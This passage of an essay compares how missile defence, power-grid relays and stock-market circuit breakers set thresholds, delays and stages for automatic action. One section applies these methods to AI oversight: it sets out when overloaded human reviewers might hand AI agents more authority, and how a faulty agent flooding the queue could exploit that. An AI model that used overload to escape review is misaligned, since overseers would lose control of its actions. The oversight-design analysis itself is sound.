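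In the most recent case, that of USS Gettysburg, people held the authority throughout. The cruiser's crew mistook F/A-18s returning to their carrier for incoming anti-ship missiles, shot one down and fired at another. In the Navy's investigation, released in December 2025, investigators judged the captain's decision wrong given all the information available on the ship. They blamed too little training with the rest of the carrier group, poor cohesion across the group, and a lack of "forceful backup", the Navy's term for sailors speaking up firmly when they think a superior is making a mistake.

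Better identification would have helped in any mode, but automatic mode would not have solved the problem. If the ship misidentifies a friendly jet as a missile, a rule to fire at missiles will fire at the jet, and faster than the crew would. Automatic mode would also have removed the only remaining safeguard, a sailor who could object.

### Whether anyone is really supervising

Work attributes the Vincennes disaster to "cognitive overload of human commanders" and argues that better automation "to help fuse and process data might have prevented the incident". This automation would help people identify what they are looking at. The decision to shoot is a separate matter, although Work's argument is often remembered as a case for letting the machine fire.

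The Vincennes's computer had the aircraft's correct altitude, but the ship's displays didn't show plainly whether the aircraft was climbing or descending, so operators had to compare successive numbers during a gun battle. The word "climbing" on the screen might have been enough to prevent the mistake, but a crew already misreading the data to fit an attack might have explained that away too.

Work's statistics are less persuasive. Misidentification caused about half the civilian casualties US forces inflicted in the Afghan operations Work cites, and human operators made most of those errors. But human operators presumably made most of the identifications too, so the figures can't show that machines would make fewer mistakes. Work does warn against expecting too much of AI, which is still brittle when conditions change unexpectedly.

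Hawley describes the same brittleness but reaches a much gloomier conclusion, because Patriot relied on a human supervisor to compensate for it. For about 20 years American air defence systems had to be under "positive human control", a requirement that Hawley says nobody clearly defined. In practice it could mean little more than "a warm body" at the console. An Army general described the difficulty of keeping that person alert as 23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by a minute of panic.

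Hawley thinks an automated system is fully automatic if its crew is badly trained, regardless of its label in the manual, but is no longer sure what training would be adequate.

Ingvild Bode and Tom Watts studied air defence systems and their failures in *Meaning-less Human Control* (2021). They argue that decades of added automation have left operators with a role that is small but impossibly demanding, so that their control over particular uses of force has become nominal. They also worry that once militaries accept this as human control in air defence, they may accept it for other weapons.

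The charge's weak point is its reliance on accidents. When a supervisor stops a wrong engagement, there is seldom a public record, so nearly all published cases are failures. Patriot also changed after 2003. Hawley reports that the Army added oversight of engagement decisions and now teaches crews to question the system's classifications, using training scenarios based on the shoot-downs. He also reports that training time has not increased much. Settling the dispute would require knowing how often supervisors stop a wrong shot in time under realistic load, and neither side has that figure.

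Until somebody produces evidence that operators can reliably supervise a complex automatic system, it is safer to assume, as Hawley does, that this is unreasonable to expect. The saturation clause assumes the opposite. If Hawley is right, officers exercise most of the human control over an automatic mode before the attack, when they write the statements and decide when to activate them. An operator's power to interrupt should then count for little in deciding how broad those statements may be.

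## How power grids set thresholds and delays

Grid engineers decide even more in advance than naval officers do. A ship's officers choose when to switch on an automatic mode, but the devices that protect a power line are always on.

A *protection relay* measures the current, voltage or frequency at one point in the grid and compares it with a setting. When the measurement crosses the setting, the relay signals a circuit breaker, a heavy switch, to disconnect a line, a generator or a block of customers. This often takes less than a tenth of a second. Speed matters because a *fault* (a short circuit, for example when a tree touches a high-voltage line) can draw many times the normal current. It can wreck equipment and throw nearby generators out of step with the grid before an operator has finished reading the alarm.

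The relay has permanent authority to disconnect its own piece of the grid, but it usually can't disconnect anything else. People can reverse a wrong trip by closing the breaker, provided the rest of the grid is still running. The ability to disconnect is still dangerous if attackers gain it, as in 2015, when they cut electricity to part of Ukraine by opening breakers.

Delays determine which relay acts first. The relay nearest a fault trips at once. A relay further away can detect the same fault, but it is set to wait, typically between a third of a second and a second or more. If the nearer relay clears the fault, the current returns to normal and the distant relay resets. Otherwise, the distant relay disconnects a larger area. The two relays can coordinate this way without exchanging messages.

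### Shedding load in stages

All the large generators in an alternating-current grid turn in step, at a speed that corresponds to a frequency of 60 hertz (Hz, or cycles per second) in North America and 50 Hz in Europe. When a power station fails, customers keep drawing the same amount of power. The difference comes out of the energy stored in the spinning machines, so they slow down and the frequency falls. Other stations can raise their output, but this takes seconds. If the frequency falls too far, the remaining stations disconnect to protect their turbines, which makes the shortage worse and can bring down the whole grid.

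*Automatic load shedding* disconnects some customers to keep the rest supplied. ERCOT, which operates the grid for most of Texas, used to shed load in three stages. Its *Summary of Nodal Operating Guide Revisions* (2024) describes a change to five stages, each of which disconnects 5% of the load after a delay of at least 0.1 seconds.

| Frequency threshold | Load disconnected at this stage | Running total |
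|---|---|---|
| 59.3 Hz | 5% | 5% |
| 59.1 Hz | 5% | 10% |
| 58.9 Hz | 5% | 15% |
| 58.7 Hz | 5% | 20% |
| 58.5 Hz | 5% | 25% |

A simple formula gives the speed of the fall:

Fall in Hz per second = frequency × shortfall / (2 × stored energy)

The 2 is there because the stored energy depends on the square of the machines' speed. Suppose customers are drawing 50,000 MW, the machines store 200,000 megawatt-seconds of energy, and a failure removes 4,000 MW of generation. The frequency then falls at 60 × 4,000 / 400,000, or 0.6 Hz a second. If each stage takes 0.2 seconds in all, half for the delay and half for the breaker to open, the next two seconds go like this:

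| Time | Frequency | Event | Shortfall afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 60 Hz | Generation fails | 4,000 MW |
| 1.17 s | 59.3 Hz | Stage 1 delay begins | 4,000 MW |
| 1.37 s | 59.18 Hz | Stage 1 disconnects 2,500 MW | 1,500 MW |
| 1.72 s | 59.1 Hz | Stage 2 delay begins | 1,500 MW |
| 1.92 s | 59.06 Hz | Stage 2 disconnects 2,500 MW | None: 1,000 MW surplus |

The frequency now rises, and 90% of the load stays connected. The example leaves out the extra output from other power stations and the drop in demand as motors slow down, both of which would make the frequency fall more gently.

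A single stage that disconnected 25% at 59.3 Hz would also have stopped the fall, but it would have cut off two and a half times as many customers. It would have left a surplus of 8,500 MW, enough to raise the frequency at almost 1.3 Hz a second and perhaps make generators disconnect because they were turning too fast. Small stages let the response match the shortfall before anyone has had time to measure it.

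The delay prevents false alarms. A fault elsewhere can briefly distort the voltage that the relay uses to calculate frequency, and a tenth of a second gives that distortion time to pass. Waiting much longer would be dangerous. With a two-second delay in this example, the frequency would fall to 58.1 Hz, below all five thresholds, before the first customer was disconnected.

The percentages also depend on disconnected neighbourhoods drawing power from the grid. If homes on one local line use 10 MW while their solar panels supply 7 MW, disconnecting them relieves the grid of only 3 MW. If the panels supply 12 MW, disconnecting them makes the shortage worse. EPRI's *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026), from an American electricity research institute, reports that load shedding has tended to deliver less than planned in major events over the past five years, and lists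 small local generators among the likely reasons. A rule can therefore have the right threshold and still fail because its action no longer has the planned effect. Some grid operators now display how much load each stage would actually disconnect.

### Arming before acting

A *remedial action scheme* takes a planned action when a particular problem occurs in the grid. EPRI's example reduces a generator's output, or disconnects the generator, when a line becomes overloaded. Many of these schemes must be *armed*, or made ready, before they can act.

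Suppose a 2,000 MW power station sends its output over two lines that can each carry 1,200 MW. If one line fails while the station is at full output, the other will be overloaded by 800 MW. Engineers can work this out years in advance and install a scheme that disconnects 800 MW of generation as soon as either line fails. At night, when the station produces 900 MW, one line can carry all of it, so disconnecting generation would only do harm. An operator, or a computer that monitors the flow, therefore arms the scheme only when output exceeds 1,200 MW.

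Arming limits the damage from false signals. If the scheme is armed for 10% of the year, and a faulty sensor is equally likely to report a lost line at any time, nine false reports out of ten will have no effect. But an operator can forget to arm the scheme. Automatic arming removes that risk but adds another measurement that can be wrong.

Other fields could also separate arming from acting. The conditions for arming change over minutes or hours, so people have time to consider them, while the condition for acting can change in an instant. A designer could let measured saturation arm a machine's extra authority but still require a specific outside event before the machine uses it. A false reading of the overseers' workload would then not be enough to make the machine act. However, the machine would sometimes fail to act when it should, as with any rule that requires two measures to agree.

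In the Patriot shoot-down of the F-18, the system was already in automatic mode with a false track to fire at, so making a launcher ready caused it to fire. Arming a system is a separate decision from acting only if the condition for acting has not yet been met, and whoever arms the system needs to be able to see whether it has.

### The overload that looked like a fault

On 14 August 2003, the alarm system failed in the control room of FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility. Three high-voltage lines touched trees and disconnected. The operators didn't know, so they "took no action", according to the official investigation quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Task Force Reports on Failures Behind Blackout*. They weren't saturated with decisions, and a workload model that counted alarms would have shown a low workload that afternoon.

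The power that the lost lines had carried shifted to the remaining lines. Just before 16:06, a relay disconnected the heavily loaded Sammis–Star line, which had no fault on it. The failure spread within minutes, and about 50 million people lost power.

The relay was of a type that divides voltage by current. During a fault the voltage drops and the current rises, so the result, measured in ohms (Ω), is low. The further away the fault is, the higher the result, so a relay that backs up others at a distance needs a high setting. But a severe overload also lowers the voltage and raises the current. These invented figures are for a 345,000-volt line rated for 2,000 amperes:

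| Condition | Voltage | Current | Voltage ÷ current |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal flow | 199 kV | 1,000 A | 199 Ω |
| Overload | 169 kV | 2,500 A | 68 Ω |
| Distant fault | 120 kV | 3,000 A | 40 Ω |

A relay set to trip below 75 Ω disconnects the line in the last two cases. This is right for the fault, but in the overload it removes a line that could probably have carried the extra current for some minutes, and pushes its load onto neighbouring lines that are already under strain. Their relays may then trip for the same reason.

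The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force (2004) called for mandatory reliability rules with substantial penalties. One of the rules that followed concerns *relay loadability*, the amount of current a line can carry before its relays disconnect it. NERC, which writes North America's grid reliability standards, wrote the rule, and FERC, the US energy regulator, approved it in *Transmission Relay Loadability Reliability Standard* (2010). The rule gives owners 13 criteria to choose from. Under the first, a relay must not trip at or below 150% of the line's highest seasonal rating for a load lasting about four hours. Owners must check this with the voltage at 85% of normal, as it might be in an emergency.

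For the line in the table, 150% of the rating is 3,000 A and 85% of the voltage is 169 kV, which gives 56 Ω. A setting of 75 Ω would break the rule. A setting of 55 Ω would comply, and would still detect the distant fault at 40 Ω. (Real relays also take account of the timing between voltage and current, which differs between faults and ordinary loads and helps to tell them apart.)

The rule limits the relay's authority to faults and leaves moderate overloads to people, who have time to deal with them. But a lower setting can miss some very distant faults, so owners may need other relays to cover those.

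It is less clear how much the rule would have helped in 2003, because extra minutes are useful only to operators who know something is wrong. NERC's *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004) places the causes before the Sammis–Star trip, in people's decisions and failures to act, and rejects explanations such as "the alarm processor failed". That is reasonable as an account of who was responsible, but the relay settings also mattered, since they helped turn a local failure into a regional one.

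### Texas operators acted first

In February 2021, extreme cold shut down power stations across Texas. FERC and NERC's *The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages in Texas* (2021) reports that an average of 34,000 MW of generation was unavailable for more than two days, equal to nearly half of the state's record winter demand up to that year.

This shortage developed over hours, so people could respond. In the early morning of 15 February, ERCOT's operators ordered utilities to disconnect customers by hand, and increased the amount of load to cut several times within the hour. They stopped the fall in frequency at 59.302 Hz, just above the 59.3 Hz threshold at which relays would have begun disconnecting customers automatically.

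Unlike a frequency relay, operators can order cuts before the frequency falls, choose how much to cut, and try to rotate the outages so that no one is without power for long. The rotation largely failed in Texas. According to American City & County's *Federal report highlights Texas grid failures*, the cuts reached 20,000 MW and more than 4.5 million people lost power, some for as long as four days. Even so, the grid survived, and the automatic stages remained in reserve in case the operators were too slow.

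That reserve had a gap between 59.3 and 59.4 Hz. Texas power stations were allowed to disconnect after nine minutes below 59.4 Hz, but the load-shedding relays did not act until the frequency fell to 59.3 Hz. The frequency stayed below 59.4 Hz for more than four minutes without ever reaching 59.3 Hz. Had it settled at 59.35 Hz, the relays would not have acted, and after nine minutes the stations could have disconnected in the middle of a shortage. Each setting was defensible by itself, but together they left a narrow band in which only people could prevent a collapse. An extra load-shedding stage with a higher threshold and a longer delay, say a minute or two, would cover that band.

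Manual and automatic cuts can also fall on the same customers. If an operator has already disconnected a neighbourhood, a relay can't reduce load by disconnecting it again. If operators used up the circuits assigned to the automatic stages, those stages would shed little or none of the load listed for them in the table of percentages. FERC and NERC therefore recommended that utilities keep the two sets of circuits separate as far as possible. Similarly, wherever a machine serves as a backup for people, what people do early in an emergency must not use up the resources the backup needs.

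### Spain and Portugal, 28 April 2025

On 28 April 2025, the grid collapsed even though automatic load shedding worked as designed. ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, set up a panel of 49 experts to find out why.

The problem was high voltage. Voltage depends on *reactive power*, the part of the power flow that moves back and forth in each cycle without doing useful work. Equipment that absorbs reactive power lowers the voltage. Many Spanish wind and solar plants absorbed it in fixed proportion to their output, regardless of the voltage. When their output fell, they absorbed less and the voltage rose.

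Half an hour before the blackout, operators in Spain and France dealt with two episodes of *oscillations*, in which power swings back and forth across the grid. They reduced exports and reconnected lines, which calmed the oscillations but also raised the voltage, because lightly loaded lines produce reactive power. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), the expert panel's separate briefing on its findings, and Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* describe what happened next.

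| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| From 12:32:00 | Large renewable plants reduce output by about 500 MW, and the voltage rises |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada trips, disconnecting 355 MW |
| 12:33:16 | 727 MW disconnects near Badajoz |
| 12:33:17 | 928 MW disconnects across several provinces |
| 12:33:19 | Frequency falls, and Spain and Portugal begin to lose step with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France disconnect |
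| 12:33:24 | The last link to France, a direct-current line, disconnects |

Each plant that disconnected had been absorbing reactive power, so its loss raised the voltage further and tripped the next plant. *The Iberian Blackout* (Albustami and Taha, 2025), which draws on the panel's final report, reports that the plants behind the Granada transformer had been absorbing 165 megavars (the unit of reactive power).

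The frequency was falling because generation was now short, and the load-shedding relays correctly responded by disconnecting customers. But this did nothing about the high voltage that was disconnecting the generators, and probably made it worse. EPRI notes that, on grids in general, shedding load tends to aggravate high voltage, and so does disconnecting power stations. A device that can only disconnect things therefore can't correct the frequency without risking higher voltage. Two Spanish utilities that own power stations, Iberdrola and Endesa, paid for EPRI's review, but the physics is not in dispute. Albustami and Taha, citing the final report, say that high voltage was widespread before and during the shedding. The shedding may have hastened the collapse, but it didn't start it, because the cascade was already under way when the frequency fell.

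The panel concluded, as quoted in Power Magazine, that the defence plans were "not sufficiently equipped to prevent a fast, overvoltage-induced cascading collapse". *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout*, from the British energy research centre UKERC, quotes the panel's finding that Spain and Portugal would have lost synchronism with the rest of Europe even with much more energy stored in spinning machinery. That energy slows a fall in frequency, as the formula above shows, but it would not have saved the grid because the collapse began with overvoltage.

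Some relays at the power plants were set to trip at a lower voltage than the rules required, and some had no delay, so a brief spike was enough to disconnect the plants. Even correct settings left little margin, because Spain allowed its 400 kV grid to reach 435 kV at times, and plants had to stay connected only up to 435 or 440 kV, depending on their age. When the Granada transformer tripped, the voltage on its 400 kV side was only 417.9 kV, within the normal European range. Overvoltage protection can respond to the voltage on the other side of a transformer, which operators watching the main grid may not see.

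Each of these relays protected its own equipment, but nobody had made sure that their combined actions would leave the grid running. The relays on the lines to France did protect the wider system. T&D World's *The Iberian Outage* credits protective devices with keeping the loss of synchronism from spreading deeper into Europe.

Spain could also have lowered the voltage with its *shunt reactors*, large coils that absorb reactive power. At 12:32, about 58% of their capacity was connected. Operators had disconnected some of them during the oscillations, when the voltage was low. The actions that made the problem worse were automatic, but operators had to reconnect the reactors by hand, and the final 38 seconds were too short for that.

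Automatic reactor switching is an established technique. EPRI reports that France's grid operator uses it for about half of its reactors. In Sweden in 2022, 35 reactors switched automatically after a seven-second fault and helped prevent a collapse. The panel recommended that grid operators automate reactor switching, check the settings of plant relays, and update defence plans to respond to fast voltage changes.

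Human workload was a factor earlier in the day. EPRI counts more than 100 manual switching actions that affected voltage that morning, and warns that so many can impair operators' awareness of the situation. More staff or better tools might have helped then, but by the last minute no number of operators would have been enough.

### Applying grid methods to human overload

Grid frequency is an unusually good trigger because relays can measure it to within a few thousandths of a hertz, it is nearly the same across the whole grid, and a fall always means that generation is short of demand. No measure of human workload is nearly as good, so a designer who copies the grid's stages and delays won't get the same reliability. North American utilities also have to review cases where their relays operated incorrectly, which gives them a way to correct bad settings.

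The staged structure is still useful. When requests to a team of reviewers pile up, the system could first pause low-priority work, then call in more reviewers, and only after that let the AI decide a limited class of reversible cases. The delay before each stage should be longer than the previous stage takes to work. On the grid, a stage takes a fraction of a second to work. If extra reviewers need half an hour to arrive, a system that gives the AI more authority after five minutes does so before they can help.

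The Spanish blackout suggests also checking whether the remedy suits the cause. A growing queue may mean that too few reviewers are on duty, or that a faulty agent is producing hundreds of bad requests. Letting the agents act without approval would relieve the reviewers in both cases, but in the second it would also let the faulty agent carry out its bad requests. Queue length alone can't distinguish the two cases, so before giving the agents more authority, the system should take a second measurement that might, such as the share of requests that come from a single agent.

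## How stock markets stop trading instead of handing it over

Stock exchanges also use automatic triggers for events that move too fast for people, but these give the machine authority only to stop trading. The halt gives people time to find out what has happened, switch off a faulty trading program or place new orders, whereas a missile defence system deals with the shortage of time by acting without people. Stacey Cunningham, then president of the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE), gave this reason for halts in IFLR's *PRIMER*, saying that a pause lets investors absorb information and decide what to do.

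A price movement triggers the halt, regardless of how busy traders are. Pausing is usually a safe default, but during a halt someone who needs cash can't sell, and a fund becomes hard to value when the shares it owns aren't trading.

### The two American rules

A *market-wide halt* stops trading in all US shares when the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, falls far enough below its previous close. The trading site futures.io lists the levels in *Circuit Breaker*. The index values below assume a previous close of 6,000.

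| Fall | Index value | Before 3:25 p.m. | From 3:25 p.m. |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7% | 5,580 | 15-minute halt | Trading continues |
| 13% | 5,220 | 15-minute halt | Trading continues |
| 20% | 4,800 | Market closes for the day | Market closes for the day |

The 7% and 13% halts can each happen only once a day. After a 7% halt, trading doesn't stop again until the index is 13% below its previous close.

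*Price bands* apply to one share at a time, under a plan that the exchanges run jointly. The full text appears in the SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Notice of Filing of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026), from the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US share trading. During the regular day, from 9:30 a.m. to 4 p.m., the bands work like this:

1. A computer averages the share's trades over the past five minutes to get a reference price. It updates the reference only when the average has moved by at least 1%, and keeps each new one for at least 30 seconds.
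2. It sets a band on either side. For shares above $3, the band is 5% for large companies and 10% for most others. Cheaper shares have wider bands, and many bands double in the last 25 minutes of the day.
3. If the lowest price at which anyone offers to sell drops to the lower band, or the highest bid rises to the upper band, a 15-second wait begins. Trades can still take place at the band but not beyond it.
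4. If traders fill or cancel all the orders at the band within 15 seconds, trading carries on. Otherwise the share's main exchange pauses it for five minutes and then tries to reopen it with an auction.

Suppose a large company's shares have averaged $100 over the past five minutes, so the bands are $95 and $105. A burst of selling brings the lowest offer down to $95. Buyers then have 15 seconds to take all the shares offered at that price, or trading stops. If the auction five minutes later matches buyers and sellers at $92, that becomes the new reference price, with bands at $87.40 and $96.60.

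The 15-second wait prevents false triggers, as the tenth-of-a-second delay does in a load-shedding relay. The wait stops one mistaken order from halting a healthy market.

Because the reference price follows the market, the bands respond to the speed of a fall, not its total size. A share that lost 0.5% a minute would be down 18% after 40 minutes without touching its lower band, since the five-minute average would never be much more than 2% above the current price. This is reasonable if the bands are meant to catch errors and sudden shortages of buyers, because a steady fall already gives people time to think. The market-wide rule measures from the previous close, so it would eventually respond to a slow fall of the whole market.

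### New rules for the night

American exchanges are extending their hours. Hindustan Times' *23×5 trading begins Dec 6* (2026) names Nasdaq, NYSE Arca, Cboe EDGX, MEMX and 24X as the exchanges that will open overnight. According to ABC News' *US stock markets to launch overnight trading late Sunday* (2026), the first session was due to run from 9 p.m. Eastern time on 6 December 2026 to 4 a.m. Private venues already offered overnight trading, but it made up only 0.8% of volume in the second quarter of 2026.

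The overnight rules, which the SEC approved in August in its *Joint Industry Plan; Order Granting Approval of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026), are cruder than the daytime ones. Each share gets one pair of price bands for the whole night, based on its closing price and its last trade price as of 7:45 p.m. The lower band is 20% below the lower of those prices, and the upper band is 20% above the higher. If a share closed at $100 and had fallen to $90 by 7:45 p.m., it could trade anywhere between $72 and $120 that night.

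Each band must also be at least $3 from its reference price, or $1 for shares that closed below $1. A $5 share can therefore fall 60%, to $2, and a share at $3 or less has no effective lower limit.

Overnight, venues reject orders priced beyond a band but don't pause trading when the price reaches it. The exchange that lists the share can halt it, but it then stays halted for the rest of the session. The exchanges told the SEC that they expect too few traders to be awake for a reopening auction to work. They have a point, because a pause helps only if someone uses it to reconsider or to bring in new orders.

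The exchanges expect the bands to affect about one security a night, based on past trades on a private venue that rejects orders more than 20% from its own reference price. The data leaves out the rejected orders, so the exchanges tested 18% bands, assuming that a security with orders beyond 20% would also have some just short of it. The estimate is a guess about a market that is about to change. The exchanges plan to replace the rules with sliding bands by late 2027, once they have real data.

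### A five-second pause and a local slowdown

The price bands exist because of the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when US share prices fell more than 5% in a few minutes and recovered almost as quickly. *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by staff of the CFTC and SEC, the regulators for derivatives and for shares, describes two automatic safeguards that operated that afternoon.

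The first was in the market for E-mini futures, contracts whose value follows the S&P 500. Many traders had placed stop-loss orders, which sell automatically once the price drops to a set level. Each sale can push the price down to the next trader's level. At 2:45:28 p.m. the exchange's computer detected that the latest price was about to set off a chain of these orders that would move the price by more than six points, or about 0.6%. It paused trading for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price began to rise.

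The five-second pause probably helped machines more than people. Nobody can reassess the economy in five seconds, but trading programs can send new orders in that time, and as FIA's *special report cftc and sec hold first meeting joint advisory committee* explains, the exchange can match them against waiting stop-loss orders. The pause also may not have caused the whole recovery. The gap between buying and selling prices soon returned to normal, according to the FIA report, but far fewer orders were waiting in the market than before.

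Under the second safeguard, the NYSE slowed or briefly paused automatic trading in a share when its price moved too sharply, so that more buyers could arrive. Other exchanges kept trading the same shares at full speed. Critics argued that brokers sent their orders to those exchanges, where there were few buyers, and drove prices down further. Defenders replied that the slowdown attracted buyers who absorbed some of the selling. The CFTC and SEC staff left the question open in their preliminary report.

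Procter & Gamble, 3M and Accenture fit the critics' account. According to CME Group, which runs the E-mini market, the NYSE had put all three into its slower mode, and they kept falling after the futures had turned upwards. CME has an interest in showing that its own pause worked and a rival's didn't. The slowdown also can't explain the whole episode. The exchanges later cancelled trades in securities that had fallen by 60% or more, and about 70% of those securities were exchange-traded funds. Almost all of these funds had their main listing on NYSE Arca, a separate exchange.

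Still, a pause at only one exchange is a poor design, because it gives traders in a hurry a reason to move to a competitor that remains open. The later price bands apply at every venue that trades the share.

### More than a thousand halts in a morning

The new bands were tested most severely on 24 August 2015, when share prices dropped sharply at the opening. The S&P 500 didn't fall the 7% needed for a market-wide halt. InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide* reports that the bands caused 1,278 separate halts, of which 1,058 were in 327 exchange-traded products, an average of more than three each.

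An exchange-traded fund's price normally stays close to the value of the shares it owns, because traders profit from closing any gap. That morning, nearly half of the shares these funds held didn't start trading on time at the NYSE, which had its own safeguards for a disorderly opening. Traders who couldn't tell what a fund was worth had good reason not to buy it. One safeguard had removed the information that another depended on. This explanation is incomplete, because a large fund of Nasdaq shares also swung wildly even though those shares opened on schedule.

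The halts didn't reliably bring buyers back. According to SIFMA's *SEC Investor Advisory Committee meeting*, Eric Noll, who ran the brokerage Convergex, told the committee that market makers, the firms that stand ready to buy and sell, often stayed out of the reopening auctions. Another critic, quoted in InvestmentNews' *ETF scrutiny continues after chaos of Aug. 24*, thought the five-minute halts were too short for the underlying markets to settle, so some securities halted again almost at once.

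Markets Media notes that the bands could also hinder a recovery. They restrict a price returning to a fund's actual value just as they restrict one moving away from it. Suppose a fund is worth $50 but reopens at $35 because few buyers have returned. With 10% bands, nobody can pay more than $38.50 until the reference price rises, and a rush of buyers at $38.50 triggers another pause.

The exchanges changed the reopening procedure in 2017. A pause now normally lasts until the share's main exchange reports a reopening price, and other venues can't resume trading without new price bands. In most cases, a pause therefore lasts at least five minutes, and longer if the reopening auction isn't ready.

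### China's four trading days

China's market-wide rule took effect at the start of 2016. A 5% move in the CSI 300, an index of large Chinese companies, stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% move closed the market for the day.

On 4 January, the first trading day of the year, the index fell 5% shortly after 1 p.m. When the market reopened, the loss reached 7% in about seven minutes. On 7 January the index fell 5% within a quarter of an hour of the opening, and the loss reached 7% less than three minutes after the halt ended. Trading ended for the day within half an hour. The securities regulator suspended the rule that evening. It said the rule hadn't been the main cause of the fall but had made it worse by leading some investors to trade early as the index neared the threshold.

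The two Chinese thresholds were only two percentage points apart, in a market where falls of more than 5% had occurred several times the previous summer. In the American market, prices can fall another 13 points after a 7% halt before trading closes for the day. Chinese investors who still wanted to sell after the first halt therefore had a strong reason to do so in the first minute after trading resumed, before the second threshold closed the market.

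### Four halts in March 2020

The American market-wide rule had its first real use at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, when it stopped trading four times in ten days, each time at the 7% level.

| Date in March 2020 | Time of halt | S&P 500 at the close |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 9:34 a.m. | −7.6% |
| 12 | 9:35 a.m. | −9.5% |
| 16 | 9:30 a.m. | −12.0% |
| 18 | 12:56 p.m. | −5.2% |

On three of the four days, the index closed lower than it had stood at the halt. Shares were losing value because the economy was shutting down, and a halt can't change that. In a filing that the SEC published, the NYSE describes the rule as slowing the effects of extreme price declines, so the lower closes don't mean the halts failed. The index never fell 13%, and trading continued to the normal close every day. The SEC made the rule permanent in 2022.

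### The magnet effect

The Chinese regulator was describing what economists call the *magnet effect*. When traders know that trading will stop at a certain price, they hurry to trade before the price gets there, and their trades push it there faster, which speeds up the move that the halt was meant to stop.

Avanidhar Subrahmanyam set out the theory in *Circuit Breakers and Market Volatility* (1994). Someone who needs to sell many shares would rather spread the sales over time, because selling them all at once lowers the price. If a halt might prevent the later sales, accepting a worse price now becomes worthwhile.

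As an invented example, suppose a share trades at $94 and trading will stop at $93. Ten investors each have a block to sell, and selling half a block lowers the price by six cents. If each sells half now and half later, the first round takes the price to $93.40 and trading continues. If each sells the whole block now for fear of a halt, the price drops by $1.20, to $92.80, and the halt happens. Each investor has acted sensibly, without panicking, but the danger of a halt exists only because the others are also selling early.

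Subrahmanyam also considered two markets that trade the same asset. When only the larger one has a halt, traders move to the smaller one as the price nears the threshold. Prices become calmer in the larger market and more volatile in the smaller one. The NYSE's critics said something close to this happened in 2010, 16 years after he published it.

*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Hui Chen, Anton Petukhov, Jiang Wang and Hao Xing, 2024) reaches the same result in a different way. Its model has two groups of investors, one more optimistic than the other. The optimists borrow money to buy extra shares. While the market is open, they can sell a little each time the price drops, so they never lose more than they own. Once the market closes they can't sell, and further bad news could wipe them out. So they have to pay off their loans before the halt by selling shares to the pessimists, who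 will buy only at a low price. Because everyone can foresee this, the price starts to fall in advance.

In the model, a rule that halts trading when prices fall to a threshold lowers share prices, makes them more volatile, and makes them more likely to reach the threshold. The pull toward the threshold gets stronger as the price approaches it.

Two features of the model limit how well it applies to actual halts. A halt in the model lasts until the end of the day, which resembles China's 7% rule or the American 20% level much more than a 15-minute break. The investors are also fully rational and understand what is going on, so the model can measure the harm from a halt but not its main intended benefit, which is giving investors time to think.

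A threshold could also plausibly keep prices from reaching it. A trader who hopes to profit by pushing a share's price far down has less to gain if trading stops after a 5% fall, and a patient buyer may prefer to buy just above the threshold.

### What the data show

The magnet effect is hard to detect because steep falls often accelerate anyway. A fall that speeds up as it nears 7% is little evidence of the effect unless we know what the price would have done without the rule.

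Some American evidence supports the magnet effect. On 27 October 1997, under an older rule based on points, trading stopped for half an hour after the Dow Jones index lost 350 points. When trading resumed, the index lost another 200 points in less than half an hour, which closed the market for the day. Michael Goldstein and Kenneth Kavajecz studied that day in *Trading Strategies during Circuit Breakers and Extreme Market Movements* (2004) and found behaviour consistent with the effect.

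The four trading halts of March 2020 are only weak evidence against a magnet effect. A working group of exchanges and trading firms reported in 2021 that it had found no significant effect. But three of the halts came within six minutes of the opening bell, and the one on 16 March came almost immediately. Bad news had arrived overnight, and the index opened at or near the threshold, so investors had hardly any time to see the threshold coming and rush to sell before it was reached. Only the halt on 18 March, which followed a fall of more than three hours, offers a fair test.

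Pauses in single shares are more common, so there is more to study. Nikolaus Hautsch and Akos Horvath used Nasdaq order data in *How Effective Are Trading Pauses?* (2019) and found that traders behave differently when they expect a pause. Pauses helped the market find a new price, but afterwards volatility was higher and the gap between buying and selling prices was wider. This counts against defending pauses as a cooling-off period, although it fits the idea that they give people a chance to change their minds. Jonathan Brogaard and Kevin Roshak, in *Prices and Price Limits*, found that extreme price movements became rarer as the exchanges phased in price bands. A strong magnet effect should have made them more common. But part of the improvement is automatic, because the bands forbid the most extreme trades.

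The Chinese evidence is just as divided. The two days on which the market closed look like clear cases of the magnet effect, and *The Magnet Effect of Circuit Breakers and Its Interactions with Price Limits* (2020), by Kin Ming Wong and colleagues, reports one. After the regulator withdrew the rule, the CSI 300 fell by about 5% on 11 January and about 6% on 26 January, both less than the 7% that had triggered a closure. This suggests that the rule deepened the earlier falls, but the comparison covers only two days with the rule and two without it. Investors also had other reasons to sell in the first week of January, when the currency was weakening and a ban on sales by large shareholders was about to expire.

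China separately limits how far the price of an individual share can move in a day, and for most shares the limit has long been 10% in either direction. *Statistical Properties and Pre-Hit Dynamics of Price Limit Hits in the Chinese Stock Markets* (Wan and colleagues, 2015) examined every share on the Shanghai and Shenzhen exchanges from 2000 to 2011. It found the opposite of a magnet effect, as prices tended to cool off when they neared the limit.

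Traders can exploit a limit without rushing to beat it. *Daily Price Limits and Destructive Market Behavior* (2019), by Ting Chen and colleagues, used account records from Shenzhen. Large investors tended to buy shares on the day they hit the upper limit and sell them the next day. The limit left other buyers with unmet demand, which carried over to the next morning. The more the large investors had bought, the more the price later fell back.

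These results plausibly differ because the pull depends on what people lose if they sell too late. Missing a sale by five minutes is a nuisance, while being locked in until the next day can ruin somebody with debts. That would explain why the clearest cases come from rules that could close a whole market for the day, with a second threshold close behind the first. Nobody has tested this properly, because whole-market halts are so rare. The new American overnight rule might provide some evidence, since a halt there lasts for the rest of the session, but the exchange decides case by case, so investors can't see a halt coming at a particular price.

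### Other triggers with known thresholds

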